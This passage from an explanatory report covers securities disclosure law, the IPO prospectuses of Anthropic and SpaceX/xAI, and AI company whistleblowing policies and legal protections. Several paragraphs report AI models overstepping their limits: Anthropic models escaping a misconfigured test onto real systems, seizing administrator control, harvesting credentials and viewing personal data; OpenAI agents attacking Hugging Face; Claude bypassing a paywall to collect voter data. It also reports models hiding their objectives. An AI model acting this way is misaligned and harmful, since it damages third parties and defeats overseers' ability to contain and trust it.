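The two laws also treat silence differently. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored heavy fuel oil, and a coming international limit on sulfur in ship fuel threatened demand for the oil. The company did not discuss the limit in its filings, and its shares fell about 41% when it announced that customers were giving up storage space. Investors argued that Item 303 had required a warning. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that investors cannot sue under the relevant part of Rule 10b-5 for a "pure omission." They must identify a half-truth,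 a statement that the missing fact makes misleading.

| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The registration statement | Any statement that reaches investors |
| What buyers must prove about intent | Nothing | Deliberate or reckless deception |
| Company omits a required fact without making any other statement misleading | Buyers can sue | Investors cannot sue; the SEC still can |
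| Who can sue | Buyers who can trace their shares to the offering | Anyone who relied on the deception when buying or selling |

If a company discovers an incident four months after listing and leaves it out of its quarterly report, Section 11 doesn't cover that report. Under *Macquarie*, investors also can't win a suit over the omission unless it makes something else in the report misleading. Investors therefore have less power to penalize silence by the time the lock-up ends, when studies of earlier IPOs found the most delay in reporting and the most inflated profits.

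### Warning of something that has already happened

In March 2018, Google found that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private profile data to outside developers for about three years. An internal memo warned that disclosure would draw regulators' attention and comparisons with Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had told investors that privacy and security failures could damage its business. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet said these risk factors had not materially changed. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the bug in October.

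Alphabet's shareholders sued under Rule 10b-5. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, allowed much of the case to go ahead. It reasoned that a warning that something could happen may mislead investors if the company knows it has already happened. The court reached this conclusion even though Google had fixed the bug before the reports came out. It did not decide whether Alphabet had deceived anyone, and no jury did either, because Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

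Some other courts are more lenient because they read risk factors as statements only about the future. The Supreme Court agreed to hear a similar case against Facebook, then dismissed it in November 2024 without settling the disagreement. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so their lawyers have to take the Ninth Circuit's view seriously. If an AI company's agents have broken into someone's network, the company should write that they have done so and may do it again, not just that they "could".

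### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's risk factors are 69,800 words long, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta when it listed (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). They fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, while SpaceX's fill 38 of more than 250 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

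The filing describes the break-ins by Anthropic's models as actual events. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that four models reached real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, after an error in tests with an outside partner left the test environment connected to the internet. One model, stuck on an impossible task, found a stored password and took administrator control of a third party's system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic told investors that it had found no evidence that the models tried to evade human oversight, and that it had suspended some of its cybersecurity tests.

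Anthropic had announced all four of these failures by September, although Almazora calls them previously undisclosed. The prospectus described them to investors, and the company is legally liable for that description. It also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next base model for more than a month while it improved its defenses against theft. This clearly matters to investors, because the filing warns that similar pauses could delay revenue and help competitors.

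The prospectus says less about the staff. It acknowledges that concern about catastrophic risk exists even "within our organization" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). That phrase does not tell readers how many employees are worried, or that Jacob Coxon had resigned over the danger a month earlier. The filing is more specific about the work Claude has taken over from people. Claude writes a growing share of the company's code and performs some of its safety research, which a misaligned model could undermine. Anthropic also says its models have become better at hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result."

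The filing discloses that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had sent Anthropic a compulsory demand for information that same month. Almazora lists consumer protection, privacy, and product safety and security among its subjects. A demand for information is not yet a lawsuit, so Item 103 may not have required Anthropic to mention it. But if Anthropic had left it out while warning that regulators might investigate, it would have invited the objection that succeeded against Alphabet.

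Anthropic kept changing the prospectus after publishing it. Its first amendment, on 2 November, added third-quarter results and a new warning that the company might "imminently" meet the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets its safety rules (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). In a further amendment on 10 November, nine days before trading began, Anthropic told investors that it had met the definition, based on the models it expected to build rather than those it had observed.

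Readers disagree about how frank the filing is. Mills calls it "an unusually candid warning." Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the danger "quite a lot," mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. They are judging by different standards. Few companies have told investors that their product might endanger humanity, but Anthropic's leaders have spoken about that risk more bluntly elsewhere. Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. If that estimate is sincere, an investor would reasonably want to know it.

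### What SpaceX told investors about Grok

SpaceX acquired xAI about three months before it published its S-1 in May 2026. Shortly before that publication, several safety nonprofits and two former OpenAI employees who had founded an AI watchdog group wrote to potential investors. They warned of "unpriced risks" at xAI and wanted more information about its safety practices (*Former OpenAI Staffers Warn That xAI’s Poor Safety Record Could Complicate SpaceX’s IPO*). They wrote that investors "need more information to reasonably price" the company's AI business (quoted in JBizNews, *AI Safety Coalition Urges SpaceX Investors To Weigh xAI Risks*).

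A version of SpaceX's prospectus that Reuters saw in April said that agencies around the world were "actively investigating" matters including the use of AI and the distribution of harmful content. SpaceX warned that it could lose access to certain markets because of the investigations, some of which concerned sexually abusive images, according to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

In the public filing, SpaceX also warned that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which produce sexual images or abrasive speech with fewer safety filters, could bring regulatory scrutiny and damage the company's reputation. It had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints that Grok had created sexualized images (*SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*).

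The $530 million is more informative than the warnings. Under US accounting rules, a company records a loss from a lawsuit once the loss is probable and the company can estimate it, so SpaceX expected to pay something. The published total does not show how much relates to Grok. That total is 0.03% of SpaceX's expected $1.75 trillion listing valuation, so the harm to the people in the images could be severe without much effect on the share price.

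Some of the filing's wording is open to the *Alphabet* objection that it presents an existing problem as hypothetical. *SpaceX Warns That Grok's NSFW AI Is Risky Business* (2026) quotes the filing's reference to "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery," although the complaints alleged that Grok had already produced such images. SpaceX could answer that no one who read about the investigations and the $530 million in the same filing would think the problem was hypothetical. This defense is reasonable because courts consider the document as a whole.

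The filing included part of the information requested in the letter. Investors can use an estimate of legal costs to price complaints that people have already made, but not to learn how xAI tests its models or how likely a much larger accident is. Devin Kim alleges in a lawsuit that xAI neglected such dangers, but one engineer's claim would almost certainly fall below Item 103's 10% threshold.

SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, also wrote about what SpaceX's filing left out about xAI, including whether SpaceX had considered testing xAI's assets for a loss of value. The group was waiting for the SEC to publish its comments on the filing, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. Those comments would come too late to help investors decide whether to buy shares in the offering.

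### Does listing make a company more candid?

The State of AI, a news site, argues that it does. For years Anthropic could talk about existential risk with few consequences, and doing so even helped its brand. In a prospectus, the same warning is a statement to investors, who can sue the company over it. The two filings give this argument some support, because SpaceX would not have had to publish its litigation reserve, or Anthropic its training pause, if they had stayed private. OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus. When it does, its lawyers will have to decide what to say about the 50 or more incidents that it had not made public when California sued.

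The law requires a prospectus to disclose what investors need to know. Bhaskar Chakravorti argues that AI companies should write a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects. That duty governs how the directors run the company, but it does not require the prospectus to mention every injury.

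Under the test, even candor about safety can count as a risk. Anthropic warns investors that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

Liability also makes filings longer, because a company seldom faces legal trouble for warning about too much. Its lawyers add risks until an important fact sits among dozens of routine ones. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing closely and found it repetitive and mostly boilerplate. The company chooses what goes into the two-page summary that is supposed to help readers. In January 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, opened a review of Regulation S-K that aims to cut immaterial disclosure. Shorter filings would make real incidents easier to find, unless companies used the new rules to leave them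 out.

The filing's length matters less to professionals. Journalists found the four break-ins in it within hours of publication, and large investors can pay people to read it. But an incident that the company described in one vague sentence would be much harder to spot.

Confidential review delays these disclosures. Anthropic submitted its draft on 1 June and made its S-1 public 147 days later. The review may have improved the document, though. Almazora cites a Reuters report that the risk section was longer in the public version than in a confidential one. New incidents and the FTC's demand, rather than the SEC's review, could explain some of the added length.

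Companies also become cautious about what they say outside the prospectus. US law restricts how they can promote shares during an offering, and a careless interview can count as promotion. When *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's 2004 IPO, Google had to add it to the prospectus. Lawyers often tell executives to say as little as possible during this "quiet period," which for Anthropic runs until about the middle of December. But the restrictions do not stop a company from calling the police, and SEC rules let it continue to publish ordinary factual information about its business, so a company that blames the quiet period for its silence about an incident probably has another reason. Anthropic disclosed the false police tip while it was preparing to list, and the day before it published the S-1 it disclosed that Claude had got around a paywall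 to collect voter counts in Georgia without permission.

Arbitration could weaken the disclosure rules more, because much of their force comes from the threat of a large lawsuit. The SEC used to discourage companies from listing with a clause that forced shareholders into arbitration, but in September 2025 it announced that such a clause would no longer affect its decision to let a registration take effect. If each shareholder has to bring a separate case, someone who lost $500 will rarely file one, and the $9.8 billion claim in the example could shrink to the amount a few large funds choose to pursue.

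Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, amended its corporate statute in 2025 in a way that appears to rule out arbitration clauses that leave shareholders unable to sue in any court. SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024, so Delaware's rule does not protect its shareholders. Arbitration is usually private, so even if a fund won a case by obtaining a company's internal messages about an incident, the public might never see them.

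## Raising a safety concern inside the company

A company's lawyers can't decide whether an incident belongs in its prospectus until someone tells them about it. That person is often an engineer or a reviewer of flagged chats, several levels below the executives who sign the filing. Most employees who see a problem probably try their own company first. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that three-quarters of the people who received awards from the SEC's whistleblower program had first tried to deal with the matter internally. This figure leaves out employees who never went to the SEC because their employer fixed the problem.

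### From the manager to the board

Suppose an engineer notices that nobody is monitoring a new model during its overnight tests. There are five main places to take the concern, starting with the closest:

| Route | What it can do | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Pause or change the tests the same day | The manager, who may also be responsible for the deadline |
| Safety or legal team | Judge how dangerous or unlawful the problem is | Team heads, who answer to executives |
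| Anonymous hotline | Hide the engineer's name and create a record | Usually compliance or legal staff |
| Safety committee | Recommend more safeguards or a delay | Usually executives, who can reject its advice |
| Board | Overrule or replace executives | Directors, who get most of their information from executives |

Telling a manager is the fastest way to raise a concern, and usually the best one if the problem is an oversight. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) recommends discussing AI safety concerns in the normal course of work first, because judging them can take a lot of background knowledge. But a manager who has promised to finish testing by Friday has a reason to think monitoring can wait.

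The company's lawyers may recognize that a problem breaks the law or must be disclosed in the prospectus, and executives tend to listen to them. But the lawyers represent the company, not the employee who raises the concern. What the employee tells them may be legally privileged, in which case the company decides whether anyone outside sees it.

A hotline can hide the engineer's name, but someone at the company still decides what to do with the report. At OpenAI, the compliance team runs the hotline, the Integrity Line. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns for better protection of AI workers, Anthropic takes anonymous reports through NAVEX, a hotline provider. The reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, or to its president, Daniela Amodei, if they concern that officer. Jared Kaplan held the role when AIWI reviewed the policy. He and Amodei are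 both founders of Anthropic, so few people would lose more if its share price fell.

OpenAI has two committees that could act on the engineer's concern. Before a model's release, the Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on what the model can do and makes recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release. An employee who uses the hotline can't count on reaching either committee, because the compliance team decides whether to pass the concern on.

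A safety concern can be dropped at each level of management it passes through. If four people in a chain each pass on 70% of the concerns they hear, only 24% reach the board. Each person may sincerely think the other 30% are too minor to pass on, so this can happen without anyone hiding anything.

A stock market listing gives employees another way to raise a concern. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the audit committee of a listed company's board to have a procedure for receiving complaints about accounting, including anonymous ones from employees. That requirement now applies to SpaceX and Anthropic. It doesn't cover model safety, but an audit committee that received a safety complaint this way would find it hard to claim later that the board didn't know about the problem.

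### The channel that SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 gives some employees a way around the chain of managers. Under the text that the California Legislature passed, a large frontier developer must provide a "reasonable internal process" with these features:

- Employees can report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53's rules for developers.
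- The company must update the person every month on the status of its investigation and on what it has done in response.
- The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person.

The quarterly sharing matters most, because a manager who thinks a concern is trivial can't stop it from reaching the board. But directors who rely on quarterly reports could hear of a warning almost three months after an employee sends it, and the attack on Hugging Face was over within days. The law also doesn't require directors to discuss the warning or act on it.

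Only "covered employees" have a right to use the channel. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, points out that this could include everyone who works on information security or only a small part of the safety team. Contractors are not covered, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behavior.

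The engineer's concern about unmonitored tests might qualify if the model could carry out a cyberattack causing more than $1 billion in damage. A reviewer's concern that OpenAI should have told the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar would probably not have qualified, even if SB 53 had been in force in June 2025. A shooting by a user isn't among the kinds of catastrophe the law lists, and few shootings would reach its casualty threshold.

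LawAI also found that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but "reasonable cause" for the law's protection against retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and still be unprotected if the company works out who sent the report.

The penalties are weak too. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for violations such as not reporting an incident, but not for failing to provide this channel. LawAI puts the fine for violating California's whistleblower protections at no more than $10,000, though an employee who suffers retaliation can also sue.

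### How the companies' policies compare

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, scored five companies' whistleblowing policies in its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (November 2025). Google scored 4.9 out of 10, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. The top three scored well on protection for AI safety reports but badly on how they handle reports once filed. No company scored above 3 for its investigations, and all five scored zero on employees' ability to appeal the outcome.

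These scores partly depend on what the companies said about themselves. Google had not published a dedicated whistleblowing policy, but it came first because it described its internal rules in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Meta did not answer the survey. The scores are out of date for OpenAI, which revised its policy in January 2026, and for Anthropic, which has since published a policy. In its review of OpenAI's revision, AIWI found that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had still not published theirs.

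| Company | Published a whistleblowing policy? | Scope | Anonymous reports | Who handles reports | Stated protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, in 2024; revised January 2026 | Misconduct and any good-faith AI safety concern | Yes, with two-way contact | Compliance, with other teams | No retaliation for good-faith reports, internal or to public authorities |
| Anthropic | Yes, after the November 2025 review | Legal breaches, safety concerns, pressure to cut corners, misleading claims about AI | Yes, through NAVEX | Responsible Scaling Officer or president | No retaliation; covers former staff and contractors |
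| Google DeepMind | No, only Google's code of conduct | Same categories as Anthropic | Yes | Several channels listed in the code | No retaliation, including against contractors |
| Meta | No, only a code of conduct | Breaches of the code; nothing specific to AI safety | Yes | Hotline run by an outside provider | No retaliation |
| xAI | No | Breaches of the law | Yes, but no technical safeguards specified | Legal and compliance | No retaliation; protects reports to regulators |

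The entries for Google and xAI, and those on Anthropic's scope and protection, come mainly from the 2025 survey. Meta's code of conduct refers to a whistleblower policy, but the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reports that the policy is not publicly available.

xAI's narrow scope is a serious weakness, because a dangerous model may not break any law until it hurts someone. Devin Kim, the engineer who is suing xAI, says he warned that neglecting safety would lead to unlawful acts. Under a policy that covers only breaches of the law, a manager could reply that none had happened yet.

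OpenAI's policy is much broader, but the company handles reports of misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. If an employee reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. An investigator gathers documents and interviews people. If an employee reports an AI safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this review is not "a formal investigation" and sets no deadline for it, though the team tells the employee when it ends.

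OpenAI has a reasonable argument for the distinction. Researchers constantly disagree about whether a model is safe enough, and treating each disagreement as an accusation would make people defensive. But the distinction also gives someone who reports a false expense claim a firmer timetable than someone who reports a dangerous model. The policy's section on safety concerns doesn't mention SB 53's monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors, which OpenAI may handle under a separate procedure.

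Employees may be able to choose the stronger process by how they describe a concern. OpenAI lists failing to follow its Preparedness Framework, its published rules for managing severe risks, as an example of a safety concern. SB 53 also makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its own published framework, and OpenAI classes violations of AI safety law as misconduct. An engineer who thinks the unmonitored tests break the framework should therefore cite both the framework and the law.

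The independence of OpenAI's reporting channels is harder to assess. In December 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticized OpenAI for running them through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. In its revised policy, OpenAI puts the compliance team in charge but doesn't state who that team reports to. AIWI reviewed the new policy, but it isn't a complete outsider, because it had sent OpenAI its criticisms of the old one and discussed them with the company.

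The Information reports that one company, which it doesn't name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter during AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their policies.

### The warnings about testing at OpenAI

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. They worried that OpenAI couldn't gauge how advanced the models were or keep them secure. Executives replied that the tests had to move forward "as quickly as possible" so the models could come out on time. Reporters who saw the messages described them in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 29 September 2026).

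The two employees say the company took no extra security measures in response. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the article, they also say staff had been raising concerns about testing for months, and that the company ignored the concerns or acted too slowly. In other messages, employees asked whether the software OpenAI used for everyday security work had vulnerabilities.

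OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes all safety reports and concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. He acknowledged that it needed to improve its safety practices faster, and said it had slowed some AI development and was changing how it does research and testing. In his reported comments, he did not deny that the exchange took place.

The emails are good evidence that the employees gave the warning and that executives responded with a deadline. The claim that nothing changed afterwards is weaker because it relies on the accounts of two people who may not have known about every measure. It is not certain that better monitoring would have prevented the attack, but it could well have shortened it, since OpenAI found out about the attack from Hugging Face.

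Journalists are also more likely to hear about warnings that came true. If OpenAI's executives received 50 warnings that spring and 49 were about dangers that never happened, ignoring the one that came true would look less reckless than it does in isolation. But even without predicting the attack, they could have seen that a company testing how well its models can hack should watch the tests.

The executives cited pressure to meet a release date, and nothing in the reported emails connects that date to the IPO. OpenAI was probably preparing its draft registration statement at around the same time, and a late model could have made the company less attractive to investors. But a private company competing with Anthropic and Google would also want to release its models on time.

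The warning reached people with the power to act on it, so a better hotline would have made little difference unless it brought in someone less committed to the schedule, such as the board's safety committee. The published accounts don't establish whether the employees tried to involve anyone like that.

Taking a concern to the board may not be enough to resolve it. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a longer dispute about protecting OpenAI's technology from spies. Five people familiar with the matter said employees began raising concerns with top leaders and the board before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some employees concluded that management cared more about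 keeping up with competitors than about security.

OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted systems. One of Reuters' sources said that in August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. This was the month after the Hugging Face attack and more than three years after the first warnings.

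By late September, OpenAI had announced that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after researchers raised safety concerns. The company had already suffered a public scandal, so the decision doesn't show that the same warning would have stopped a release in the spring.

### Do more internal reports mean fewer lawsuits?

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) suggests that companies with more internal reports do better in court, although a company might worry that encouraging employees to report problems will create damaging evidence. The study, the best known on this question, analyzed more than 1.2 million internal reports by employees of listed US companies. The data came from NAVEX, the provider Anthropic uses.

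They compared how heavily employees used each company's reporting system with the company's lawsuits and settlements over the next three years. An increase of one standard deviation in reports was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less money paid in settlements. That increase is roughly the gap between an average company and one with more reports than five in six others. For a company that would otherwise pay $500 million in settlements, the difference would be about $100 million.

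The reports need not have caused the difference. The number of reports depends both on how many problems a company has and on how willing its employees are to mention them. In a hypothetical example, a badly run company and a well-run one might look like this:

| | Problems | Share that employees report | Reports | Unreported problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly run company | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |
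| Well-run company | 60 | 50% | 30 | 30 |

A well-run company gets more internal reports, and it would probably face fewer lawsuits even if it ignored every report, because it has fewer problems to begin with. Lawsuits could also reduce internal reporting, since employees who are already suing their company, or have watched colleagues do so, may take their next complaint to a lawyer instead of the hotline.

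It is also unclear how well the result applies to AI safety. Many hotline reports concern workplace matters such as harassment, and fixing those mainly prevents lawsuits by employees, whereas the people suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge never worked for the company. Still, the study is decent evidence that more internal reports do not lead to more trouble in court, and it gives managers reason not to treat a lack of hotline reports as a sign that all is well.

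### What a useful report contains

A complaint that the company "isn't taking safety seriously" is easy to agree with and then forget. The engineer who noticed the unmonitored tests could write something like this instead:

> On 4 and 11 May, nobody was monitoring 9 of the 40 overnight tests of the new model. I found this in the test logs in the team's shared folder. I don't know whether the model reached the internet. I think this breaks our published safety framework, which SB 53 requires us to follow. Please stop the overnight tests until someone can watch them, and tell me by Friday whether you will.

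The manager can check the logs in a few minutes. The engineer separates what the logs show from what is still unknown, which makes the report harder to dismiss as speculation. The request is small enough for one person to approve, and because it has a deadline, the engineer can treat the lack of a reply by then as an answer.

The details in an anonymous report can reveal its author. OpenAI says it can't see the technical data that would identify someone who uses its Integrity Line anonymously, but if a report draws on test logs that only three people can access, their manager can guess who wrote it. The employee might leave out how they found the problem, but that would make the report harder to check.

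The engineer should leave the logs in place and tell others where to find them. OpenAI's policy treats taking documents out of its computer systems as theft unless the law protects it, and an argument about copied files can easily distract people from the tests.

### Signs that a channel is failing

Outsiders have little information about how well AI companies' internal reporting systems work. In an August 2024 letter, the Office of Senator Warren (2024) asked Altman how many reports the Integrity Line had received since it opened that March, and how many had reached the board. Those are the right questions for any company. In a comparison of six AI developers, however, AIWI found that none published the outcomes of its employees' reports. Anthropic has at least committed to monitoring and reviewing how well its system works.

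Employees can see more of the signs of trouble. One is a reply that mentions only the schedule without addressing the danger, like the one OpenAI's executives reportedly gave. Another is hearing the same warning from several people who don't know about each other's reports. A missed monthly update is easier to recognize, and where SB 53 applies, it means the company is breaking the law.

Personal contacts also seem to work better than the official route. Security researcher Patrick Wardle and his colleagues found a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private chats. He told The New York Times that their report sat unprocessed in OpenAI's official system until he contacted friends at the company and its security chief, Dane Stuckey. OpenAI then fixed the flaw. Wardle was an outsider using a different channel, but a hotline report from a new employee without influential friends could also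 go unprocessed.

How a company treats people who report problems can also affect whether employees raise concerns. When researchers at Hacktron, a security firm, showed OpenAI in July how they could break into its systems, Stuckey disparaged the lengths they had gone to. He later apologized, and the company paid them $6,500. Employees have much more to lose than a bounty, and they notice what happens to colleagues who speak up. Three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the fall of 2026 say it punished them for being outspoken about safety or working with outside researchers, which the company denies, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Even if OpenAI's account is correct, colleagues who believe the researchers may keep their next concern to themselves.

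## Which outside disclosures the law protects

If a company doesn't act on an employee's warning, the employee can take it to a regulator, the police, a member of Congress or a newspaper. But most US workers are employed "at will", which means an employer can fire them for any reason that no law forbids. A whistleblower who is fired therefore has to find a law that forbids firing someone for that disclosure.

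No single federal statute protects outside disclosures by everyone who works at a private company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a patchwork of laws that mostly cover specific kinds of wrongdoing and tend not to cover AI safety warnings. Each law also sets rules for who can report, who can receive the report and what the worker must believe, so a worker can lose protection for a true and important warning by sending it to the wrong office.

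| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | What they must believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 806 | Employees of companies with registered securities or SEC reporting duties, and of their consolidated subsidiaries and contractors | Mail, wire, bank or securities fraud; breaches of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, a supervisor or an internal investigator | Reasonable belief that the conduct is a violation |
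| Dodd-Frank Act | Employees of any company, listed or not | Possible breaches of securities law | The SEC, in writing, before the retaliation | Reasonable belief that a violation is possible |
| Federal contractor laws | Employees of federal contractors and subcontractors | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety; some waste and lawbreaking connected with the contract | Congress, inspectors general, contract officials, law enforcement, courts, management | Reasonable belief |
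| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | Breaches of federal, state or local law | Any government or law enforcement agency, a supervisor or an internal investigator | Reasonable cause to believe that there is a violation |
| California SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who are responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate or fix the problem | Reasonable cause |
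| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Breaches of law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body, usually after trying to tell the employer | Reasonable belief |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Breaches of law; substantial and specific danger to employees or the public | Government agencies, courts, a supervisor | Good-faith belief |
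| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | Workers, contractors, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, the authorities and, under some conditions, the public | Reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true |

An early draft of New York's RAISE Act had a whistleblower section, but lawmakers dropped it, so AI workers there rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers every industry. Illinois's general whistleblower law already covers reports of public dangers, so workers there don't have to depend on SB 315. Texas, where SpaceX has its headquarters, has no general whistleblower statute for the private sector.

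The EU directive is the only law in the table that can protect someone who goes to the press. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. A worker can report to the company or directly to the authorities. The AI Office opened an encrypted tool for such reports in November 2025. Before going public, the worker must normally report to the authorities and wait three months, or six in some cases, without seeing appropriate action. The worker can skip this step if the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or probably achieve nothing.

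These rights depend on where a person works. Someone in OpenAI's Dublin office could use them, but someone in San Francisco who reported a breach of European law to the AI Office probably couldn't. California's statute wouldn't help either, because it covers only breaches of American law.

### The gap before a listing

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. Section 806 protects employees who report suspected fraud or breaches of SEC rules, even if they tell only their own manager. But it applies only if the company already has securities registered under the Securities Exchange Act or is required to file regular reports under it.

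A company going public normally meets that condition when the SEC declares its registration statement effective, usually the day before trading starts. Submitting a draft or publishing the S-1 isn't enough. Many of Sarbanes-Oxley's other rules use the term "issuer," which the act defines to include a company whose registration statement is filed but not yet effective. Section 806 instead has its own list of covered companies, which omits companies at that stage. A court would probably conclude that Congress omitted them deliberately.

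Section 806 therefore did not cover Anthropic's employees for about 24 weeks, from the first draft to the listing, while the company was deciding what to tell investors about its models' break-ins. OpenAI's employees have been in the same position since June 2026 and will be until the company lists. xAI's employees gained coverage when SpaceX listed in June 2026, nine months after Devin Kim lost his job at xAI.

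(A private company can also come under the Act without an IPO if it has at least 2,000 shareholders of record. The count leaves out employees who received their shares as pay, so a large AI company can stay below it.)

Section 806 might still protect an employee who made a report before the company was covered. It bars a covered company from punishing an employee for a report, but doesn't clearly require the company to have been covered when the employee made the report. Someone who warned about a draft prospectus in August and was fired for it in December, after the listing, might therefore have a claim. If courts read the section that way, a company that wants to fire a critic has a reason to do so before it lists.

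Dodd-Frank partly fills the gap because it applies to private employers too, but it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers about suspected violations of securities law, and the company fired him before he had told the SEC anything. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him.

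The Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation doesn't cover an employee of a private company who reports a problem to a manager and is fired before writing to the SEC. Yet most people start with a manager, as three-quarters of the SEC's award recipients did. The Supreme Court's reading of the law therefore favors employees who skip the internal channels that companies want them to use.

The employee's report must also concern securities law. The SEC can act if a company misleads investors, including the private investors who fund it before a listing, but it is not a safety regulator. An employee who writes only that a model is dangerous has not reported a securities violation, but may have done so if they add that the company told investors the model was safe when tests showed otherwise.

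For people who work in California, section 1102.5 closes much of the gap. The text in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5* (2026) covers reports to managers and to any government agency, at both listed and private companies. But it doesn't protect contractors, or stop an employer from acting against someone who reveals trade secrets, which could include almost any technical information at an AI company. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law, but it doesn't stop their employer from firing them.

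So the gap before a listing is widest outside California. If an engineer at an unlisted company in Texas tells a manager that the draft prospectus is misleading, probably none of the laws in the table applies. Sarbanes-Oxley also made it a crime at any company to retaliate against someone for giving federal law enforcement officers truthful information about a federal offense. But that provision doesn't cover telling a manager, and the employee would have to persuade a prosecutor to bring a case.

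### Dangers that break no law

Many of the dangers that worry AI researchers don't involve breaking the law. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body. It is unclear whether any law would have protected that person, because running a badly contained test isn't obviously illegal.

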